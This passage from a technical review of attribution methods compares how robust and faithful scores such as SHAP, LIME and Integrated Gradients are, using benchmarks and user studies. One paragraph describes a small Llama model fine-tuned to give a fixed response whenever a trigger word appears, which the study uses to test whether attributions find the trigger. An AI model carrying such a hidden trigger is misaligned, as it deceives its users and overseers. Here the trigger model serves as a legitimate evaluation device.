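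One test measures robustness by max-sensitivity, using a network with sharp bends where the gradient jumps while the output barely changes. The table shows the results for the trained networks. The last two columns give the mean squared error of the attribution scores, and lower values are better throughout the table.

| Method | Max-sensitivity, network with sharp bends | Error, cancelling features | Error, interacting features |
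|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 96.6 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17.9 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 17.5 | 0.061 | 0.089 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.7 | 0.574 | 0.131 |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 55.2 | 0.253 | 0.104 |
| LIME with a lasso penalty | 2.8 | 0.113 | 0.093 |

Shapley value sampling is the most robust method and has the lowest or nearly the lowest errors, so one method can rank at or near the top on both properties even when the correct scores are known. But the comparison is only approximate, because Lee and colleagues measured robustness on one network and errors on others.

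Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the large differences between them probably come from the precision of their estimates. The less precise estimate is worse in all three columns.

The benchmark also exposed a bug in the widely used Captum library. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a handcrafted network with irrelevant features, while every other method scored zero. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong layer, and the error disappeared when they corrected this. Rankings of attribution methods therefore depend on how each method is implemented.

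Lee and colleagues also tested image networks, using images in which they knew where the relevant shape was. When the backgrounds carried no information about the class, between 94 and 96 per cent of the attribution fell inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68 to 71 per cent for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background more, since its accuracy was also lower. The test therefore can't distinguish a less faithful attribution method from a model that relies on the background.

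### Language models

In another test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. A good attribution should assign the response to that word. For the version that responded most reliably, removing one part of the prompt at a time put the entire score on the trigger. Shapley value sampling put 0.67 of the score there, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Integrated Gradients averages over points between two words, which don't correspond to words in real text.

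Other recent evaluations of language models also focus on faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) compares attention and gradient attributions on seven models and finds that their measured faithfulness depends on how one perturbs the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses infidelity and deletion, among other scores, on six models. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), linking attributions into a graph made them more faithful in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. It would be useful to know whether the graphs also made the attributions more robust to rewording the prompt.

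Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied features inside GPT-2 Small instead of words in its input. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features and computed attributions for the classifiers. They then switched features off or strengthened them inside GPT-2 and measured how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

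For a classifier with one hidden layer, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful. However, the attributions explain the added classifier, while the effects come from GPT-2 itself, so some of the mismatch may be due to differences between the two models.

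The experiment is also relevant to robustness, although Xie and Al-Moubayed didn't measure it. They compared SHAP scores for individual sentences with the average of those scores over many sentences. The average is perfectly robust because it is the same for every sentence. Among features active in a sentence, using the average made the attributions less faithful to the direction of the effects, lowering the correlation from 0.09 to −0.44, but more faithful to their size, raising the correlation from 0.08 to 0.37.

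### Why a ranking can't show a trade-off within a method

A comparison between attribution methods doesn't show whether making one of them more robust will make it less faithful. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues tuned one group of settings by eye for each method on each dataset, so each method contributes one point to the comparison. To measure a trade-off within a method, one would have to vary its settings.

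The points and the curves can slope in opposite directions. Suppose that a method with quality $a$ and setting $s$ has

$$\text{robustness}=a+s,\qquad\text{faithfulness}=a-s.$$

Raising $s$ lowers faithfulness by one unit for each unit of robustness it adds. Three methods with $a=2$, $5$ and $8$, all run at $s=1$, have robustness 3, 6 and 9 and faithfulness 1, 4 and 7. Both properties rank the methods in the same order, even though every method has a strict trade-off between them.

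Raising $s$ can also improve both properties of every method even when the methods' rankings on the two properties are opposed. This happens if faithfulness is $10-a+s$ instead, which gives the same three methods a faithfulness of 9, 6 and 3. A correlation across methods of either 0.7 or −0.7 is therefore compatible with $s$ improving both properties or improving one while worsening the other.

In real benchmarks, sampling error is a likely reason that robustness and faithfulness rankings agree, because methods that use too few samples rank low on both. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling show this pattern in XAI-Units.

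Differences between models can also create a correlation. LATEC can test attention methods only on transformers but tests the others on all three architectures. If attributions are steadier on the point-cloud transformer than on the other networks, attention methods will look robust only because of the network they are tested on. Comparing all methods on the transformer alone would remove this difference.

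The benchmarks do contain a few comparisons that come closer to changing one method.

- VaPGD takes several small steps that lower the model's score for the predicted class, and it scores each word by how far its vector has moved. With only one step it is the same as the gradient. For both networks and all three datasets of Yin and colleagues, taking more steps improved stability, comprehensiveness and the score based on flipping the prediction. Most gains were small. On the Yelp reviews, for example, BERT's stability rose from 0.798 to 0.832 and its comprehensiveness from 0.273 to 0.285.
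- In XAI-Units, adding a lasso penalty to LIME, which pushes small scores to zero, cut max-sensitivity on the trained network from 55.2 to 2.8. The errors fell in four of the other seven tests and rose in three. On the handcrafted network, however, the penalty raised max-sensitivity from 2.0 to 2.8, though with wide variation between runs.
- In LATEC, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP average existing methods over several baselines. On images, both averaged versions ranked better than the originals on both properties. On volumes, Expected Gradients again improved on Integrated Gradients in both respects, but DeepLIFT SHAP was worse than DeepLIFT in both. On point clouds, DeepLIFT SHAP was more robust than DeepLIFT and less faithful.

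Changing a method can thus improve both properties, worsen both, or improve one and worsen the other. Each of these comparisons covers only two versions of a method, so it can't show a trend that reverses, as infidelity did in Yeh and colleagues' MNIST results.

Researchers could use LATEC's scoring scheme to look for such turning points in other methods. They would run each method at perhaps ten settings on the same network and images, then plot its raw faithfulness scores against its raw robustness scores. Raw scores are necessary because a method's rank can fall when another method improves, even if its own attributions stay the same.

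## Tests of the faithfulness and robustness scores themselves

Attribution methods often disagree, and people use faithfulness scores to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary trained network, so we can't check directly whether a score picks the right method.

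One way to test a score is to apply it to a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) uses a transparent model to test infidelity and three other scores. The results may not carry over to real networks, though. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tried something similar in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) and found that results on very simple models didn't indicate what happened on more complex ones. They instead borrowed from psychological testing the distinction between reliability (a test gives consistent results) and validity (it measures what it should). An unreliable score can't be valid, so inconsistent results count against a score even when the correct explanation is unknown, although consistent results don't prove that it is valid.

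### Holes that give away the class

Removal scores are computed by replacing pixels with a neutral value, which produces images unlike any in the network's training data. The retraining test of Hooker and colleagues avoids this problem, but a retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that determines whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves a hole on the object's side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

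Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling. Write $I(A;B)$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the class information in the mask alone. The third term cancels the second if the filled image hides the mask, but is zero if the mask can be determined from the image, as when every removed pixel has the same colour.

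On CIFAR-10, the second term was large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues address this by making the filling hard to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and add a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise exact averages. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations are solved together. With this filling, retraining made little difference. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between the results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and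 colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which cuts the time to score one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. They call the resulting method ROAD, for remove and debias.

The new filling also changed the ranking of smoothing methods. Rong and colleagues compared plain Integrated Gradients with three versions that take the mean (as in plain SmoothGrad), the mean square or the variance of the attributions over noisy copies of the image. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and filled with the average colour, the mean ranked last of the four. With the new filling, it ranked first and the variance ranked last. So at least part of Hooker and colleagues' case against plain SmoothGrad may be due to their choice of filling. These rankings come from CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than those Hooker and colleagues used, but Rong and colleagues report that their results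 on the larger Food-101 photographs support the same conclusions.

ROAD gives little credit to an attribution that correctly marks a patch of uniform colour. It replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours, and inside such a patch that average is almost exactly the original value, so the pixels haven't really been removed.

### Most relevant first or least relevant first

A test can remove the highest-ranked pixels first, where a larger drop in output is better, or the lowest-ranked first, where a smaller drop is better. The two orders can favour different methods. Suppose four pixels contribute 5, 3, 1 and 0 to the output, and a test removes only one. Method A ranks the 5 first and the 3 last, while method B ranks the 3 first and the 0 last. Removing the top-ranked pixel lowers the output by 5 for A and 3 for B, so A scores better. Removing the bottom-ranked pixel lowers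 it by 3 for A and 0 for B, so B scores better.

This conflict disappears if the test continues until nothing is left. When contributions simply add up, as here, the average drops over all $N$ steps in the two orders satisfy

$$\text{average drop (most relevant first)}+\text{average drop (least relevant first)}=\frac{N+1}{N}\,T,$$

where $T$ is the drop when every feature is gone. The right side is the same for every attribution, so a method that does better in one order must do better in the other. (In the example, B wins both.) When the orders disagree, the cause must be early stopping, interactions between features or the filling.

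The values used to replace removed pixels seem to matter a great deal. Rong and colleagues compared how eight attribution methods ranked when the most relevant pixels were removed first and when the least relevant were removed first. When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the two rankings showed almost no agreement, with a rank correlation of −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. With the researchers' own filling method, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. They add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method can be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

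### Agreement between faithfulness scores

Tomsett and colleagues tested three scores on a CIFAR-10 network with 86 per cent accuracy, using all 10,000 test images. Two were removal scores, one removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the other the lowest-ranked first, and both stopped after at most 100 of the 1024 pixels. The third changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in output with the pixels' attribution scores. They filled removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours. The maps came from four attribution methods and an edge detector, which does not use the network.

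When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector was among the best methods. It gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and filling those areas with the average colour changes the picture little. Gradient × input came last, below a random order, although it had been the best method when the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour. Its low ranking is due in large part to negative scores, which mark pixels as evidence against the class. The network was more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, and removing such pixels can't raise its confidence much further. On the 1600 images where confidence was at most 0.8, the methods with negative scores did better than random.

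Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to test whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance, and people often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any score was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The one-pixel correlation never exceeded 0.18. A user therefore can't assume that the method with the best average gives the best map for a given image. This doesn't prove that the scores are faulty, because the most faithful method may differ from image to image. The optimised weights of Decker and colleagues varied widely between images, which suggests that it does.

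The weak agreement between scores is harder to dismiss. Across images, the one-pixel correlation score had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34 with the removal score for the most relevant pixels, depending on the attribution method. The two removal orders had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77 with each other, but these higher values may reflect greater disagreement. A large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad in the other order. If these are correlations of the raw drops, a positive value therefore means that images with good results in one order tend to have bad results in the other. The likely reason is that some predictions collapse quickly whichever pixels one removes.

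In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) find that faithfulness scores also disagree with one another on tabular classification, which leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), the methods with the lowest error around an input did not give the most insight into the prediction itself.

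Diagnosticity is one proposed criterion for choosing between scores. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines it as the probability that a score rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since nobody knows which of two serious explanations is more faithful, the practical test compares a real attribution with a random one. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), two removal scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did best. But this test is easy, and passing it doesn't show that a score can rank SmoothGrad against the gradient.

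Some comparisons are decided in advance because one method optimises the score being used, and an evaluator can make any method look best by testing it on its own objective. For example, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out that LIME's explanations are optimal for one version of infidelity.

### Removal scores of different models

Experiments on retraining often compare removal scores between two networks. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why this can mislead, using two linear models that both output 1 at the input $(1,1,1,1)$:

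$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4.$$

The coefficients are the correct attribution in both cases, but removing features from most to least relevant gives an average drop of 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$, because $f_2$ relies mainly on one feature. Interactions between features also affect the score. If either of two features is enough for the model's output, removing the first changes nothing, so even the best possible order scores low. Removing either one has the full effect if the output depends on having both.

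Infidelity has similar limits. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present, and a test removes the first, the second or both with equal probability. The output then drops by 0, 0 and 1, respectively. The best attribution is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which gives the lowest possible infidelity of $\tfrac19$, or about 0.11. The same score would be poor for a linear model.

Edin and colleagues rescale the removal scores for each model and input, so that 0 is the lowest average drop that any order of removal achieves and 1 is the highest. For short texts they try all orders, and for longer ones they use a search that keeps only the most promising orders. On short Yelp reviews, the highest average drop was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so an unscaled score of 0.25 would be nearly optimal for the first and poor for the second.

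Edin and colleagues applied the rescaling to twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. It often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model. For comprehensiveness on news articles, Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. The pattern is less uniform than they claim. For sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the ranking of models didn't change (1.0), while the ranking of methods changed slightly (0.86).

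Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made the attributions sparser and raised their removal scores. But a network that relies on fewer pixels gets higher removal scores than one that relies on more, even if the attributions for both are exactly right. Without rescaling, the rise doesn't show that the attributions became more faithful.

### Replacing the model with a random one

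Tomsett and colleagues modelled their checks on those of Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who tested attribution methods rather than scores. The best-known check from Adebayo and colleagues replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and computes the heatmap again. If the map looks the same, it can't depend on anything the network has learned. Edge detectors fail this check, and so does the constant attribution, which is perfect by every robustness score.

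A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would easily pass a test of whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomised, so passing is no evidence of faithfulness. Researchers disagree about what a partial failure means, because it isn't obvious how much a faithful map should change. For example, suppose a network computes $10x_1$ and $x_2$ in its first layer and adds them with weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ in its last. The gradient is $(10v_1,\,v_2)$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are redrawn at random from a normal distribution, the first feature still has the larger absolute score in 94 per cent of draws, although the gradient is exact for the trained network and for every random one. This happens because randomising the last layer doesn't change the first, which still amplifies $x_1$.

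If the signs are kept, the same scores change completely, because the sign of $v_1$ is now random. This may be why gradient maps changed much less without signs than with them in the last-layer test of Yeh and colleagues. It also weakens one piece of evidence against smoothing, that correlation rose slightly when they smoothed the maps without signs. The rise may occur because less noisy maps show more clearly what the unchanged layers amplify.

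### Heatmaps that move by a pixel or two

The robustness scores have problems of a different kind. Attack experiments often count how many of the top $k$ pixels stay in the top $k$. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that a heatmap shifted by one pixel can lose most of this overlap while looking the same to a viewer. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of top pixels before and after a change of the image, and let $N_w(S)$ be all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of some pixel in $S$. They replace the usual overlap $|S\cap T|/k$ with

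$$\frac{|N_w(S)\cap T|}{k}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

The overlap for Integrated Gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was near 40 per cent after the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. Allowing a shift of one pixel raised the second of these measures above 90 per cent. Kamath and colleagues made a second change for maps whose top pixels crowd into one part of an object. They pick the top pixel, exclude its neighbourhood, pick the next, and so on, which spreads the $k$ pixels out.

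The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with $k=1000$ and $w=3$. The change to the image was random noise, not a deliberate attack.

| Training | Method | Overlap | Allowing a shift of 3 pixels | With spread-out pixels as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
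| Adversarial | Gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Much of the improvement could come from chance. Each top pixel now covers a square of 49 pixels, and 1000 such squares scattered over a 224 by 224 image cover about 62 per cent of it. Two unrelated random maps would therefore score 0.62 in the fourth column, compared with 0.02 in the third. Real heatmaps are less scattered, so their chance level is probably lower, but we can't interpret a value of 0.71 without knowing that level. Spreading the pixels out makes the squares overlap less and raises the chance level further.

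A survey in the same paper is also weaker evidence for the new measure than it appears. Participants saw the maps for an original and a changed image, and 70 per cent of the results agreed with the measure. But Kamath and colleagues counted a result as disagreement only if the participant preferred the map of the original image. They counted it as agreement if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the map of the changed image.

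The objection is sound, and it changes at least one conclusion. Measured by strict overlap, Integrated Gradients is less robust on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one (0.19 against 0.26), but it is slightly more robust when the measure allows for small shifts. The objection doesn't apply to the most striking attacks, which move the heatmap much further than three pixels, such as from a truck to a cloud or from the outline of a dog to that of a cat.

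Tolerance for small shifts in the attribution map should apply to both robustness and faithfulness or to neither. Kamath and colleagues also consider averaging the attribution scores within each window before comparing maps, and prove that this never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. The averaged map is a new attribution, so a study that measures robustness on it and faithfulness on the original map evaluates two different explanations. The averaged map predicts the effect of removing a large patch about as well as the original does, but it can be far off for a single pixel.

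### Which inputs count as similar

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, question the other half of the comparison. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they object that a network may treat two inputs differently even if the inputs are close together. They call $\tilde x$ similar to $x$ only if

$$\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho\qquad\text{and}\qquad|F_y(\tilde x)-F_y(x)|\le\delta,$$

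where $F_y$ is the network's raw score for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability. Their robustness score, OSR, is the average distance between the attributions at $x$ and at similar inputs. To find such inputs they train a generator network for each image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

The test of the new score, OSR, checked whether it ranks attribution methods in the same order on a well-trained and a badly trained network. For CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. OSR gave the same order on both, while an older measure, which uses nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good network and fourth on the bad one.

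That consistency isn't strong evidence. OSR doesn't rescale the attributions, so a method that always produces small scores will look robust whatever the network. The condition on outputs is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately choose a high $\delta$, and their example images use 5. Raising one class's raw score by 5 multiplies the odds of that class by about 148. The generator's loss, as printed, is also positive until the raw score has fallen by $\delta$, and zero after that, so minimizing it pushes the images away from the original output instead of keeping them near it.

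Even a strict condition on the output wouldn't be enough, as the earlier ridge example shows. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* cites a related warning from Ju and colleagues, who consider it risky to base faithfulness scores on the assumption that faithful attributions are similar for similar inputs.

Kiourti and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between robustness and fidelity. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had low robustness and high fidelity. They measured fidelity as the correlation between the summed scores of a set of features and the drop in output when those features are set to a baseline value. This measure favours methods that multiply by the input, as a linear model shows. For $f=x_1+2x_2$ at $(1,0)$, with zero as the baseline and one feature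 removed at a time, the drops are 1 and 0. Gradient × input gives $(1,0)$, a correlation of 1, and the gradient gives $(1,2)$, a correlation of −1. The gradient has the lower fidelity even though it is the exact derivative and is the same at every input, while gradient × input changes with the input. The apparent trade-off therefore arises even in a model where robustness and faithfulness don't conflict. Multiplying SmoothGrad by the input before measuring its fidelity would show how much of the result on real networks has the same cause.

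### Trade-offs that survive a change of score

A little smoothing reduces faithfulness when it is measured as distance from the raw gradient, but the loss can disappear when faithfulness is measured by infidelity. SmoothGrad's poor results in removal tests disappear when the removed features are filled in differently, at least on the datasets that Rong and colleagues used.

Once the smoothing noise is wider than the changes one wants to explain, infidelity gets worse along with gradient distance, as it did for Yeh and colleagues on MNIST. Removal scores might not get worse, since they use only the order of the features, but nobody has tested them over the same range of widths. Adversarial training lowers accuracy whichever attribution score is used, because accuracy doesn't depend on the attribution.

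*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a general reason why so many findings depend on the score. It argues that faithfulness is not fully defined until someone specifies it for a particular use, such as the notice that a lender sends to a rejected applicant. On this view, the scores do not measure a single well-defined quantity, and averaging many of them into one rank, as Klein and colleagues do, mixes answers to different questions. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several scores, which is good advice as long as a study reports them separately.

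Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It focuses on the choices that define each method, such as the baseline and the distribution of perturbations. The results above suggest further items for studies that examine robustness and faithfulness together.

- The change of the input that the attribution should account for, including its size and the filling, with a reason for the choice.
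- The best score that any attribution could reach for the same model and input, and the scores of a random attribution, a constant one and an edge detector.
- The treatment of signs, colour channels, scale and multiplication by the input, which should be the same for both properties.
- The number of samples, and the difference between two runs on an unchanged input.
- The spread of each score over individual images as well as the mean.
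- Both scores at several settings of the same method on the same network.

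## Studies of people using the explanations

Faithfulness and robustness scores don't measure whether an attribution helps people. Some researchers have tested this by showing people attributions, asking them questions about the model and counting the correct answers. Bhusal and colleagues asked for ratings instead, which is a less strict test because ratings may reflect only how plausible an attribution seems.

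### Image or caption

Yeh and colleagues made pictures with an image of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained two networks, both more than 95 per cent accurate. In the first network's training data, the caption always matched the animal, and the network learned to rely on the image. For the second, they replaced the image with an image of the wrong class 60 per cent of the time, so the network learned to rely on the caption.

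Sixteen people then saw pictures with the prediction and an attribution map, and judged which half the network had used. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of network and attribution method, giving 32 answers per method.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Accuracy | Right answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
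| Attribution that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Guessing gives 16 right answers on average, so the three standard methods did not help. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity by about a third and added one right answer. Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human performance. However, the order of the first three methods depends on single answers, so the main finding is the gap between those three and the last method.

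That gap is large, but the last method had an unusual advantage. Its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the picture, so the method used only how far the network's output dropped in each case. The larger drop identifies the half that the network used, which is what the participants had to judge. The experiment shows that an attribution can be very useful if it is faithful to the change the user is asking about. It doesn't show that low infidelity for some other perturbation would help, and it didn't vary robustness.

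### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can learn how a model behaves from attributions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted the model's output on seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the predicted class without teaching participants anything about the model.

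There were three tasks, each with its own network.

- One network told huskies from wolves by the background, and participants had to discover this bias. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so knowing about dogs was no help.
- Another separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart.
- The third was an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per condition. Each person saw only one condition. The study compared six attribution methods with two controls, one without maps and one with maps that didn't depend on the model. The second control tests whether maps help merely by making people pay more attention.

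The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps. A star marks a significant improvement over that group.

| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
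| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the husky task, people who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted the model correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people without maps. No method helped on the fox task. The experimental condition accounted for 8.9 per cent of the variance in scores on the husky task and 4.2 per cent on the leaves task. The reported F statistics, 9.19 and 4.29, imply 22 and 11 per cent if each participant is counted once. The smaller figures may also include variation between each person's three sessions.

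Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it was the only one with a significant effect on two tasks. However, Grad-CAM's average score over the three tasks is slightly higher, and its score of 1.10 on the leaves task was not significant, while Integrated Gradients' score of 1.11 was. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on the husky task, equally well on the leaves and slightly worse on the foxes, but the published tests compare each method only with the group that saw no maps. Smoothing also changes the maps' faithfulness, robustness and graininess together, and Colin and colleagues didn't measure robustness, so their results can't show whether more robust maps explain SmoothGrad's success on the husky task.

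They measured faithfulness with the deletion score and found no sign that more faithful methods were more useful. If anything, the relation was slightly negative. This is weaker evidence against the value of faithfulness than it seems. Edin and colleagues showed that removal scores aren't comparable between networks, and the comparison within one network has only six data points. Also, the deletion score measures how well a map explains one prediction, whereas the participants had to learn a rule that holds for new images.

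Their own explanation for the fox result is that a heatmap shows which regions influenced the network's output, but not what about those regions mattered. If the ears are bright on both species, the user still doesn't know which ear shape indicates a kit fox. They support this with the finding that attributions were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. There were only three tasks, so many other differences between them could produce the same correlation. The argument is still convincing, and it implies that an attribution could be perfectly faithful and robust without containing what the user needs.

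### Audits and "what if" questions

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, come closest to testing faithfulness and robustness against each other. They hand-wrote the functions to be explained so they could construct explanations that were faithful, robust, sparse (with only two non-zero scores), or both sparse and robust. To keep participants from relying on prior knowledge, they based the tasks on invented aliens and presented the explanations as advice from an "alien researcher".

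There were three tasks:

- decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement in a diagnosis (an audit)
- decide whether a risk score would rise or fall if one measurement changed (a "what if" question)
- predict whether the function would label an alien healthy or sick, with or without time pressure.

Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people online, and 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each saw one type of explanation, studied 10 solved cases and then answered 30 questions. The groups had 7 to 13 members.

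In the audit, faithful explanations were significantly better than each of the other three types ($p<0.01$). On the "what if" questions, robust explanations did best, but among all participants they were significantly better only than sparse ones. They were significantly better than faithful ones only when the analysis was limited to the top-scoring half of each group, about five people. The p-values for those halves are also too small, because the test assumes independent scores and selecting the top scorers makes the scores dependent. For predicting the label without time pressure, faithful explanations were significantly better than sparse and robust ones. With time pressure, no difference was significant among all participants.

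Tadesse and colleagues cite this study as evidence that auditing needs faithfulness and that "what if" reasoning needs robustness more than faithfulness. They use it to argue that users should be able to set the balance themselves. (They also cite Colin and colleagues for a preference for smoothness across pixels when detecting bias. That isn't robustness, and what Colin and colleagues actually measured was how well JPEG could compress the maps.)

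The audit result follows largely from the study's design. The robust explanation was the same vector in every case, so it could not show participants whether the doctor had used the forbidden measurement, which varied from case to case. The faithful explanation contained the function's true weights, so participants could tell by checking whether the forbidden measurement had a score of zero.

### Faithful to which change

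The "what if" questions used a function with a steady trend and fast waves on top. For a measurement $x$ with a strong upward trend, its contribution is

$$20x+5\sin(20x).$$

The slope, $20+100\cos(20x)$, ranges from −80 to 120 and is negative at 44 per cent of inputs. The faithful explanation came from a line fitted very close to the input, so it roughly followed this slope. The robust explanation always gave the trend, 20.

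In an example question from Nofshin and colleagues, a measurement falls by 15. The trend lowers the output by 300, while the wave can change it by at most 10. A constant score of 20 therefore always predicts the right direction, but the slope often predicts the wrong one. Even a trend of only 1 would change the output by 15, which is still more than the wave can.

So the robust explanation was also more faithful for the change in the question. It looked unfaithful because Nofshin and colleagues measured faithfulness within 0.05 of the input, as the table shows.

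| Explanation | Error close to the input | Non-zero scores | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3.3 | 6 | 272 |
| Robust | 23.7 | 6 | 0 |
| Sparse | 23.9 | 2 | 168 |
| Sparse and robust | 23.9 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same error and number of scores. Among the top-scoring halves, people did better with the steady version ($p<0.01$). Robustness may explain this, or the steady version may have predicted large changes better, since equal error close to the input doesn't guarantee equal error for a change of 15.

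The right balance between robustness and faithfulness therefore depends on the task, but it is too simple to say that some tasks need robustness and others need faithfulness. An auditor asking about one case needs scores that differ between cases. An applicant who wants to know what a large change would do needs scores that predict its effect, and those scores happen to be steady when the function has a simple trend. If the trend differed between groups of applicants, a constant explanation would be inadequate for applicants too.

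It is also unclear whether reading the robust explanation helped anyone. Nofshin and colleagues found that people who received it on the "what if" task often ignored it and worked out the trend from the solved cases. The researchers suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore. Because the study had no group without explanations, it can't rule out that the faithful explanation misled people who would have done well on their own.

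### Small groups and uneven learners

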